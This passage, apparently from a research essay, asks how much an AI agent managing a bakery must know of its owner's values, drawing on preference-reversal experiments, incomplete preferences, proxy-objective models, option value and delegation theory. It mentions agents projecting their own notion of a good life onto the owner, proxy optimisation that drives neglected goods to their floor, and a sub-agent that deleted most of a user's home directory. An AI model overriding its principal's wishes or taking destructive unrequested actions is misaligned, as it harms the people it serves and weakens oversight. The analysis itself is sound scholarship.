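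The models tested are also old now, but their drift resembles the human surrogates' habit of projecting their own wishes, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of four models. A bakery agent told to protect the owner's long-term interests could easily do the same. It might hire a manager so that she could sleep until seven, because it learned in training that this is part of a good life, when she would much rather be at the ovens by four.

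### Where the duties run out

Professional duties can replace much of the model of the principal that the whole-values view says an agent needs. An agent that obeys the law, keeps records, takes no secret commissions and makes no unauthorised gifts will avoid many serious harms to any principal. Professional duties also supply default goals, such as a sensible balance of risk and return. Beyond these minimum standards, though, an agent must know what the principal is trying to achieve in order to serve her loyally. The legal rules repeatedly refer to those aims, as "reasonable expectations" in one case and the "purposes" of the trust in another.

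Defaults also come from experience. Certain acts need an express grant because lawyers had seen what agents did with gifts and beneficiaries. An AI agent can come up with options that no manager has had, such as using a copy of the owner's voice to phone every regular customer on their birthday, or haggling with a supplier's agent ten thousand times in a night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people haven't agreed on a norm, an AI could follow the one they would have agreed on. But to work that out, the agent needs to know what the owner, her customers and her suppliers care about, and norms were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

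Human professional roles are also much narrower than a task like "grow my bakery business". A trustee manages investments and a doctor treats illness, and their duties are manageable partly because they don't have to handle the rest of the client's life. The bakery agent would be a manager, a bookkeeper, a recruiter and a personal assistant. If the owner's Saturday market stall loses money every week, a good bookkeeper would tell her to close it, but a good personal assistant would know that she runs it to see her old friends. An agent doing both jobs needs to know how much those Saturdays are worth to her, because neither job has a rule for weighing them against the losses.

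## Whether people have a complete set of values to infer

The bakery owner may not know what her Saturdays at the market are worth to her, since she has never had to put a price on them. If an agent asks, she will probably give a figure anyway, but many psychologists think she may be making it up as she answers. If so, even a clever agent could not have worked it out from her emails beforehand. Psychologists call such an answer a *constructed preference*, one that a person forms while answering a question and that therefore depends on how someone asks it.

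*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes two extreme positions. Economists have traditionally assumed that preferences exist before anyone asks about them, while a newer school holds that people construct them from cues in the task and its setting. Most researchers fall somewhere in between and think people construct preferences mainly when they are new to something. Open-ended goals produce many new choices. For example, a baker who has bought flour hundreds of times has probably never sold 40% of her business.

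### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

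The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who values one bet more than another should choose it and ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but 144 students never chose the riskier bet and then put a higher price on the safer one. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent.

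Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds and the possible losses count for more. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the prizes was related only to people's prices, and the size of the losses only to their choices.

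They then had 14 students play for real money, after long individual instructions, and 11 of them still reversed at least some preferences. The experimenter interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of it. If persuasion failed, he described a *money pump*. Suppose a student says the riskier bet is worth $6 and the safer one $4, but would rather play the safer one. He should be willing to buy the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one and sell that for $4. He is now $2 poorer, owns neither bet, and can repeat the same trades. Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected how they really felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

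*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes experiments by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott that were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They checked whether the students had too little money at stake, had misunderstood the task or were indifferent between the options. They also considered whether people behave oddly around psychologists. None of these explanations accounted for the reversals.

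### An arbitrary first price

An agent can notice a reversal because the two answers conflict. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a problem that is harder to detect. In one experiment, 55 business students were shown wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each item for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something at that price. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so they knew which they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

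The same thing happened with an experience that has no market price. Another 132 people listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer noises, but the gap didn't close over nine rounds.

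Ariely and colleagues think that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price they are asked about falls inside that range, almost anything can decide their answer, which they then treat as a precedent. When people heard three different noises, each with a different suggested price, the first suggestion influenced their last answer more than the most recent one did. The effect also occurs without money. People choosing between noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if they were first asked about one minute, and 162 seconds if they were first asked about three.

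An agent can't detect this by checking whether its principal is consistent. Suppose it begins by asking the bakery owner whether she would work an extra evening hour for £12. She hesitates, says yes, then asks for £25 for two hours and £40 for three. The agent fits a curve to her answers, and the curve predicts her next ten answers almost perfectly. If the agent had begun with £30, her answers might have fit an equally smooth curve with prices twice as high. Her later answers are good evidence of how her price changes with the number of hours, but they can't confirm her first answer, because she based them on it.

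It isn't certain how often this happens. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on how an initial number affects later judgments, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the number is random or when people have a financial incentive to answer well. This casts some doubt on the findings of Ariely and colleagues, who used both random numbers and financial incentives. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reported that they couldn't reproduce one of the noise experiments, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that studies of what people will pay have had less consistent results than studies of factual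 estimates.

These doubts matter less for AI agents than for psychology. A person can dismiss a number she knows came from a die, but she has good reason to think a figure from her agent is informative. When OpenAI's model assistant proposes $4,000 for a London trip and invites corrections, the traveller may start from that figure when judging what budget is reasonable.

### Two interviews about the same evenings

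Suppose two agents each have to find out how many evening hours the bakery owner should spend on café deliveries and wedding cakes. Both already have the table of what she would earn from 5, 10, 15 or 20 hours a week.

One agent asks her how much an extra evening hour would have to earn to be worth working. The question is about money, so she thinks of the £11 an hour she pays her Saturday assistant, adds a little and says £12.50. At 20 hours a week, another hour would earn exactly £12.50, so the agent plans for 20 hours.

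The other agent asks her to choose between two weeks, one with 20 evening hours and £500 and one with 5 hours and £250. She pictures getting home at ten every night and picks the 5 hours, turning down an extra £250 for 15 more hours, or £16.67 an hour. Next it offers her 10 hours and £354 against 5 hours and £250. She picks the 5 hours again, turning down nearly £21 an hour. This agent plans for 5 hours and starts looking for ways to grow that don't use her evenings, such as raising prices.

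Over a 50-week year, the plans differ by £12,500 and 750 hours of her time. Each agent could truthfully tell her it had followed her preferences.

An agent that held both interviews and believed everything it heard would do worse than an agent that held only one, because its own trades could create a money pump. If a caterer offers £15 an hour for help one evening, the agent accepts because that is more than £12.50. It then remembers that she turned down nearly £21 an hour to keep her evenings free, so it hires a stand-in at £20. She has the same evening at home as before but is £5 an hour worse off.

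If she has no settled price for her evenings, no figure is right, and nobody can calculate what the 20-hour plan costs her. Ariely and colleagues suspect that this is common, and that wage earners "do not have a good idea of what their time is worth" when they trade leisure against spending. Their paper *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* also reports that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad for them even after sampling it.

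### Options that nobody can rank

Philosophers reach a similar conclusion without experiments, using the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose that after weeks of thought the owner still can't say whether she would rather have the investor's 80,000 or full control of the bakery, and that raising the offer to 81,000 doesn't help her decide. If she had valued the two options equally, the extra 1,000 should have settled it. So she doesn't prefer either option, and she isn't indifferent between them in the ordinary sense.

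Standard utility theory rules her situation out through an axiom called *completeness*: for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the theory's axioms in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He showed that if a person satisfies the others, there is still a utility function u for which

if she prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y)

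but this no longer works in reverse. A higher score doesn't mean that she prefers the option, because the function also has to give scores to options she hasn't ranked. An agent that maximises u will never choose something she considers worse than an available alternative. It will also settle every question she has left open, and another function that fits her preferences equally well might settle them differently.

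The agent can avoid this by keeping a set of utility functions and treating one plan as better than another only if it scores higher on all of them. Suppose each hour of the owner's evening could be worth anything from £12.50 to £25 to her. A 25-hour week would bring in £559, but after subtracting the value of her time, it is worse than a 20-hour week at both ends of that range, and so everywhere in between. A 2-hour week would bring in £158 and is worse than a 5-hour week across the same range. The agent can discard both without asking anything more. But a 20-hour week is better than a 5-hour week if an hour is worth £12.50 and worse if it is worth £25, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

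In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. In one argument, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad painter she names Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. She then considers a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. It seems odd that one small step could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Since Michelangelo is neither more creative than Mozart, less creative, nor equally creative, Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*.

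John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so in the middle of the series it is neither true nor false that one artist is better. It may also be that one option is better for the bakery owner and she hasn't worked out which. In that case, a better forecast of life with an investor could help her find the answer. On Chang's view, she could know every relevant fact and still have to decide. Chang thinks people can then commit themselves to one option and so become a certain kind of person, such as someone who runs her own shop. An agent that picks for her takes that decision away from her, however well it knew her beforehand.

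Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people's preferences are incomplete. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. Incomplete preferences could explain these choices, but so could other departures from those models.

### Whether practice or correction reveals a real preference

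Plott later proposed a more hopeful reading, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. He argued that people do have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, so their early answers in an experiment are only first attempts.

List's experiment at a sports memorabilia show supports him. People often want more money to give up a thing than they would have paid for it. List gave visitors one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference, about half should have swapped. Roughly 45% of professional dealers did, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, varied the incentives, repetition and feedback people had, inside and outside markets. Collins and James (2015) credit these changes with also making preference reversals less common.

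Practice doesn't always help, though. Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions in which people bid to be paid for hearing the noise. Bids within each group grew more alike, but groups that started with a suggestion of $1 didn't converge with groups that started with 10 cents. People in the $1 groups earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents in the 10-cent groups. The bidders learned from others in their group, who had all started with the same arbitrary number.

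People also have little practice with the decisions where an agent would most like to rely on it. The bakery owner can find out how she feels about opening on Sundays by trying it for a month, but she can't settle her preferences about selling 40% of the business by doing it repeatedly.

Another reply is that people's broad priorities are fairly stable, even if the amounts of money they put on things aren't. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research suggesting that people's ranking of general values, such as achievement or concern for others, usually changes slowly over years. The noise experiments support this, since the suggested price changed what people charged but not how annoying they ranked the noise compared with missing a bus or spilling an ice cream. An agent can therefore learn quite reliably that the owner cares more about her staff than about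 a smarter shopfront. It is much less likely to find a dependable number for how much profit she would give up for either, which it needs when a plan puts them in conflict.

Some economists hope to recover the number by correcting for people's mistakes. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed adjusting people's answers about gambles for known distortions, such as giving small probabilities too much weight. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this approach *preference purification*. They argue that it assumes a perfectly rational person inside each of us, whose preferences get distorted before we act on them, and that there is no psychological evidence of such a person.

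Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. Even if he had unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control, his choice could still depend on the display, because fancying the cake in front of him isn't an error in reasoning.

This is a strong objection to treating every inconsistency as a mistake with a correct answer behind it. Some inconsistencies are mistakes, as when the owner forgets that she would need a second van. But when one question makes her think about money and another about getting home late, both thoughts are accurate. To correct her, the agent would need to know how much weight each deserves, which is the exchange rate it was trying to find.

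### AI systems that ask people what they want

People's past choices may be a slightly better guide to what they will choose than their own descriptions of what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants also made 13 further choices. An agent that had seen only their earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent that had only the instructions. An agent that had seen just two past choices predicted as well as one that had the instructions.

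Part of the trouble is putting preferences into words, because instructions that an AI wrote for the same task worked about as well as the choices. People also couldn't tell which agent suited them. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

Ellis and Huang tested the agents on further choices between lotteries, which probably favoured the agent that had learned from such choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students would have appeared to have different preferences if the test had asked for prices. Even with simple gambles and a test in the same format it had learned from, the better agent was wrong about a quarter of the time.

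General statements of priorities are weaker evidence than specific requests. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data on 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Their stated priorities were a poor guide to which concrete features they rewarded. Written feedback was more useful. For example, long answers earned less extra credit from people who had requested brevity, including those who had done so in a previous conversation. Some of these differences between people were stable, which counts against the idea that people invent all their preferences on the spot. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's preferences well. A bakery agent would similarly learn more from "stop booking me on Thursdays" than from a rating of eight out of ten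 for the importance of free time.

Talking a decision through with an AI can also change what people say they value. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-generated text. The chatbots were told to support the person's reasoning without recommending anything, and their instructions named no values. Afterwards, the people who had chatted put more weight on personal goals relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, mainly because they cared more about achievement and status. People's ratings of the chatbot didn't predict how much their values shifted.

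The difference had nearly vanished by the next task, which involved no AI. The participants were also advising strangers, and might hold more firmly to their values when making their own decisions. But a brief shift can have lasting effects if it comes just before a binding decision. If an owner discusses a three-year hotel contract with her agent and signs it ten minutes later, she is bound by it long after her priorities have returned to normal.

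### Acting for someone who hasn't decided

If preferences are partly constructed, the whole-values view has a problem that more data can't solve. An agent that reads every message the owner has ever written could still find no answer about the investor, because she hasn't formed one. If its design forces it to produce a complete ranking, it will fill the gaps with preferences that its own questions created, and she may not notice, since the ranking will look consistent. Under a more modest version of the view, the agent can still learn which attributes matter to her and which plans are bad under every plausible trade-off between them, and record the rest as undecided.

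With local preferences and consultation, the owner can form a view when a real choice comes up, and the agent can ask her then. But the usual rule for when to ask assumes that she already has an answer and that asking only reveals it. If asking helps to create the answer, the agent can influence what she says. It should therefore let her name a figure before it suggests one, and frame important questions both as a price and as a choice between whole weeks. If her answers conflict, it should show her the conflict and wait. Both of them would learn more from a trial month than from another interview.

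A badly formed preference does less harm when tasks are bounded, because she commits to less at a time and can change the limits after trying them. But the limits she sets may still depend on the options she is shown. Ten evening hours looks moderate when her agents offer 5, 10, 15 and 20, but would look lazy in a table that ran from 10 to 40. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff in which people's valuations of groceries depended much more on how a quantity compared with others they had just seen than on the quantity itself.

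The norms of a professional role can settle some questions that the owner has never considered, without the agent inventing a preference for her. They could also govern how an agent asks questions. A good solicitor doesn't open by telling clients what most people accept, and gives them time before they sign. Similar rules would suit an AI agent, which could follow them without knowing anything about the client. But the norms of a role can't determine whether the agent should take the investor's money. Under the law of agency, it must go by the owner's "reasonable expectations", and she may not have any about this yet.

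## How horizon, breadth, stakes and reversibility each change what must be known

An owner who hasn't decided what her evenings are worth can still delegate a lot of work, because many jobs don't depend on the answer. A job is more likely to depend on it if the agent works for a long time, can affect many attributes, can cause large losses or can take irreversible steps. These features often occur together, but each has a separate effect.

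The length of a task does not by itself determine how much an agent must know about a person's values. An agent that waters someone's houseplants for a year can affect only the plants and the water bill, and the owner can replace a plant that dies. The agent needs to know which plants grow best in dry soil, but almost nothing about the owner. By contrast, an agent chosen to make decisions for a patient who is now unconscious might have one minute to accept or refuse an amputation that would improve her chance of surviving. To choose well, it must know how she would weigh that better chance against being able to walk, work and live alone.

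These two cases differ in every feature, so it helps to change one at a time. An agent that spends an afternoon answering a baker's emails from flour suppliers needs to know less about her than one that answers all her email, including messages from her staff and her brother. Choosing paper bags and choosing flour both involve trading cost against quality, and she can change either order next month. But a wrong guess about flour could lose her regular customers in the meantime, so the agent needs to know more accurately how much extra she would pay for better flour. The agent can choose an oven with a much rougher idea of her taste if she can return it within 30 days than if a builder is going to brick it into the wall.

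Of the four factors, a long horizon matters least on its own. Watering plants for a year means repeating the same small job about a hundred times. A long horizon becomes dangerous when small effects add up, because the principal's situation can then become very different from the one in which she set her priorities.

### What happens to the attributes a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this process in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, each attribute has a numerical level, and the principal's utility U rises with each of these levels. The attributes compete for limited resources, such as time and money, so only some combinations of levels are possible. A function C measures the resources a combination uses, and also rises with each level. Each attribute has a minimum level.

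The principal gives the agent a proxy objective. She can predict only that the agent will change the world gradually, stay within the resource limit and eventually maximize the proxy.

Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100. The same mathematics fits a bakery owner who cares equally about profit, reputation, health and free time:

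U = p + r + h + t, where p² + r² + h² + t² ≤ 100

The squares mean that each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the shared resources than the last. Suppose none of the four attributes can fall below zero. The owner starts with a profit of 2 and has 5 of each of the other three attributes, so her utility is 17, and she tells the agent only to raise profit. Suppose also that the agent is *efficient*, meaning it never takes more from the other attributes than it needs to.

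At first some resources are going spare, since the squares sum to only 79. The agent can raise profit to 5 without taking anything from the rest, and this brings the owner to 20, the best she can do. After that, every gain in profit has to come out of something else. If the agent takes evenly from the other three, she gets:

| Profit | Each of the other three | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 17 |
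| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 19.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The early losses are so small that she might not notice them, but the last unit of profit lowers her utility by 6.5 units. She is worse off than when she started once profit passes about 8.8. An efficient agent might instead drain one attribute before moving on to the next, in which case that point comes at a profit of about 7.2, shortly after her health has reached zero.

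The last row illustrates Theorem 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. If the agent's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't have settled. The theorem holds for any continuous proxy that rises whenever one of its attributes does.

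Being at the floor may not be a disaster, and in this example the owner still ends up with 10. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that the outcomes that are both possible and tolerable form a closed, bounded set. Roughly, if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches something impossible or unacceptable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

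Suppose the first unit of profit lowers the owner's health by 1, the second by 2, the third by 4, and so on, doubling each time. If her health starts at 5 and can't fall below 0, the agent can add two whole units of profit, which lowers her health by 3 and leaves her down by 1 overall. If her health can fall to −100, the agent adds 6 units of profit and lowers her health by 63, so she is down by 57. If it can fall to −1,000, she is down by 502. But if every unit of profit reduced her health by only half a unit, the first condition would fail, because she would gain from every step and the agent could go on forever without leaving her worse off.

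The proof holds however the agent optimises. For any level of utility, one of the possible outcomes that give the owner at least that much has the highest profit. If her health in that outcome is above its floor, the agent can raise profit slightly by cutting her health slightly. Profit is then higher than in any possible outcome that gives her the chosen level of utility, so her utility must be below that level.

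The stakes therefore depend on the floors. An agent that can only make the owner tired does limited damage whatever its goal leaves out, but one that can put her in hospital or close the shop may do much more.

In the model, if the agent knows about a fixed number of attributes, the owner gets a smaller share of the best possible utility as the total number she cares about grows. In the bakery example, an agent that knows about one attribute out of four leaves the owner with half of the best possible utility, 10 out of 20. With one out of sixteen, she would get a quarter. In general, if she names J of her L attributes, she gets √(J/L) of the best possible utility. Naming three of the four would leave her with 17.3, slightly more than she started with, even though the fourth has gone to zero.

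Greater breadth also makes the spare resources run out sooner, because more attributes draw on them. Suppose profit starts at 2 again and the three other attributes stand at 4. Profit can rise to about 7.2 before the spare resources are gone. If staff goodwill and family time also stand at 4 and draw on the same resources, profit can rise only to about 4.5.

### How often the owner has to look

Until profit reached 5, the agent served the owner perfectly well, although it knew only one thing about her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this through the *sensitivity* of each attribute s:

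sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) ÷ (∂C/∂s)

The first term is how much her utility rises with a little more of the attribute, and the second is how much of the shared resources that increase takes. In the example, the sensitivity is 1/(2s), so it starts at 0.25 for profit and 0.10 for the other attributes. When profit reaches 5, the sensitivities are all 0.10. Above 5, profit is the attribute she cares about least.

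Theorem 3 applies when the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities. If the agent is efficient and the usual diminishing returns hold, every gain in the proxy within some region around the present state is also a gain for the principal. Naming the right attribute matters, because if she had told the agent to improve her health and nothing else, the spare resources would have taken her only to 18.8.

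She also has to change the goal before the agent leaves that region. Proposition 4 supplies the rule: multiply the agent's top speed by the check-in interval, and if it can't travel further than the edge of the region in that time, she is sure to gain. Suppose the agent raises profit by a fixed amount each month and takes evenly from the other attributes when it has to. Her utility at the first check-in is then:

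| Rise in profit per month | Check-in after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A quarterly meeting is ideal for an agent that adds 1 a month but disastrous for one that adds 4. The safe interval between meetings also shrinks as profit rises. If the agent adds 1 a month, the owner can wait three months when profit is at 2, but only one month when it is at 4.

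This is the best formal support for the view that local preferences and regular consultation are enough. At each check-in, the owner needs to know which attribute matters most to her now and whether that is about to change, but she never has to rank distant possibilities. The result relies on demanding assumptions, however. She must be able to see the whole state of the business, including how her staff feel. She must also know her own sensitivities, and the experiments on constructed preferences give some reason to doubt that she does. Finally, the agent must let her change its goal.

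Efficiency is also a strong assumption. Without it, an agent could destroy much of the owner's health for a tiny gain in profit, and by Proposition 3 the best outcome she can then guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching the agent off at once. Real agents sometimes destroy things for no benefit. For example, one sub-agent deleted most of a user's home directory while tidying one folder.

Another option is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. By Proposition 2, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, however long the agent runs. But the result may be far from the best possible. Suppose the owner has a profit of 2, a reputation of 8, health of 5 and free time of 1, for a total of 16. If the agent can change only profit, it can raise her total no higher than 17.2.

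She does better by combining this rule with check-ins. At each check-in, she names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent finds the best balance between those two while holding the others fixed. The agent first trades reputation for free time, which brings her to 18.9. Trading reputation for profit then brings her to 19.8, and the next exchange brings her to 19.96. Proposition 5 shows that this process always converges to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the rule, like other proposals for low-impact agents, is hard to follow in practice.

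### Keeping a choice open

In this model, every loss can be reversed. If the agent runs down the owner's health, she can name health at the next check-in and get it back. A contract or surgery can't be undone this way, and economists have a separate theory for irreversible decisions.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a model of irreversible choice in 1974, using the example of wild land that someone can develop now, later or never. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in its simplest form, with two periods. Development in the first period is irreversible, and at the start of the second everyone learns what the land is worth in each use. Anyone who decides now based on average future benefits will develop too readily, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore the chance to learn something and choose differently.

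Suppose a hotel offers the bakery owner a three-year contract that would bring in £30,000. She doesn't yet know how much she would mind the early starts, which are equally likely to be as bad for her as losing £10,000 or losing £45,000. Signing would leave her either £20,000 better off or £15,000 worse off. The average is a gain of £2,500, so an agent that considered only averages would sign.

She could instead supply the hotel for a trial month and sign afterwards on terms worth £2,000 less. If the early starts turn out to be bearable, she signs and gains £18,000. Otherwise she declines and gains nothing. That is worth £9,000 on average, or £6,500 more than signing at once. If she had to decide about the later contract without learning anything from the trial, it would be worth only £500 to her. The difference is the *quasi-option value*, the value of what she learns by waiting:

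E[max(sign, decline)] − max(E[sign], E[decline]) = 9,000 − 500 = 8,500

where E stands for the average over the two possibilities.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule for acting now. The gain from acting now rather than never must exceed the quasi-option value plus the value of merely being able to act later. Here the gain is £2,500 and the sum is £9,000 (£8,500 + £500), so the owner should wait. Traeger also shows that quasi-option value differs from the option value financial economists use, though Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. The financial version measures the net benefit of being able to wait, which here is £6,500 (£9,000 − £2,500). That is the most the owner should pay the hotel to hold its offer open.

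An agent can recommend the trial without knowing much about her. If there is an even chance that the early starts would do only £10,000 of harm, waiting is right as long as the harm in the bad case is more than £32,000, so the agent doesn't need to know whether it is £40,000 or £60,000. The agent does need to realise that she might mind the early starts a great deal and that she would know after a month.

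Being able to reverse a decision can make even that knowledge unnecessary. Suppose the contract let her cancel after the first month for a £1,000 fee. Signing at once would then be worth £9,500 on average, more than she gets by waiting. With these figures, the agent should sign immediately if the fee is below £2,000 and hold the trial first if it is above. The agent should therefore ask how much she would lose by undoing a decision, not just whether she can undo it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes a similar point about forests. People who clear a primary forest may later be able to grow a secondary one that looks much the same, but its ecology will differ.

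Waiting can do permanent harm, and it has no value when there is nothing to learn. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the ice that melts during a delay is also lost permanently. If an agent puts off the decision about the amputation, the patient may die. The OECD also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which the value of keeping options open mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. If that holds more widely, an agent should find out what the owner's sleep is worth, if it can, before it refines its calculations about delay.

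### Trusting an agent with one kind of problem or with every kind

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from their own because that person knows more, as when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how much misalignment a principal should accept in return for better judgment.

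In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that isn't in the box before he decides for her. If he wanted what she wants, he would get her 2.33 on average. But opening the box also gives him a private bonus of 4 or penalty of 3, with equal probability, which lowers her average to 1.92. His different aims reduce her average by slightly more than his information raises it, so she should decide for herself.

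How much an agent must know about its principal's values depends on the range of decisions she delegates. Suppose she wants to hand over every decision that could arise and never expect to do worse than by choosing for herself. Herrmann and colleagues prove that her values and the agent's must then match almost perfectly. More precisely, once she learns what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer one action to another whenever she does. The proof is that if she and the agent disagreed about even one pair of actions, a decision between those two could arise, and she would lose by having delegated it.

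The theorem assumes that both sides maximise expected utility and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also assumes a very rich set of actions, in which anyone can combine two plans into a third, such as "do this if it rains and that if it doesn't". Without such a set, the decision that exposes the disagreement might never arise.

Their example of a narrower delegation is a bet on rain that costs x if it stays dry and pays 1 − x if it rains. The principal doesn't know in advance what x will be. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is so underconfident that rain is certain when it says 60% and impossible when it says 40%. If x is 0.5 and she decides alone, the bet is worth nothing to her on average. If she delegates, the agent accepts the bet only when its estimate is 60%, which earns her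 0.25 on average. She does at least as well by delegating as by deciding alone, whatever x is.

Yet the two still disagree. If x is 0.9 and the agent says 60%, it refuses the bet, while she would want to accept it because she would now be sure of rain. She can trust the agent with this bet because she would never have done better by deciding alone, but that wouldn't hold for every possible problem.

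Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, meaning the decisions and options it has access to. In another example, Alice can choose among three boxes, and Bob can choose among those three and two better ones. They have the same values, information and rule for opening boxes. Alice makes 0.67 per box on average and Bob makes 1.9, so she could pay him 1 per box to choose for her and still come out ahead. A bakery agent that can negotiate with two hundred hotels has a similar advantage over the bakery's owner. But reach can also give an agent access to much worse options. For example, an agent that can sign leases can bankrupt the owner.

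She could delegate one kind of decision several times and check the results. In simulations, Herrmann and colleagues found that a standard learning method usually led to the right choice about whether to delegate. They caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since an owner can't test an agent on a hundred mergers the way she can on a hundred flour orders.

### What it costs to reach agreement

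If an agent's values have to match its principal's closely, the two must exchange a lot of information. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much. In his model, N participants, both people and AI systems, discuss M objectives. They start with different beliefs about which of D situations they are in, and they exchange messages until they roughly agree. For each objective, their estimates must differ by no more than ε, with a high probability. Nayebi proves that in the hardest cases any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

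M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

Six objectives require six times as much communication as one, and doubling the number of participants quadruples the amount. Cutting the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it.

For a large class of more realistic methods, in which each message changes beliefs only moderately, the minimum also depends on the number of situations, D. It becomes M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the participants' beliefs were at the start. D can be very large, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a business describe more than a million situations.

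Nayebi also considers agents that learn by sampling cases, as real systems do. If a dangerous situation comes up in one order out of 10,000, such an agent may need around 10,000 samples to find it. He concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". He recommends small sets of objectives and checks focused on the most dangerous situations.

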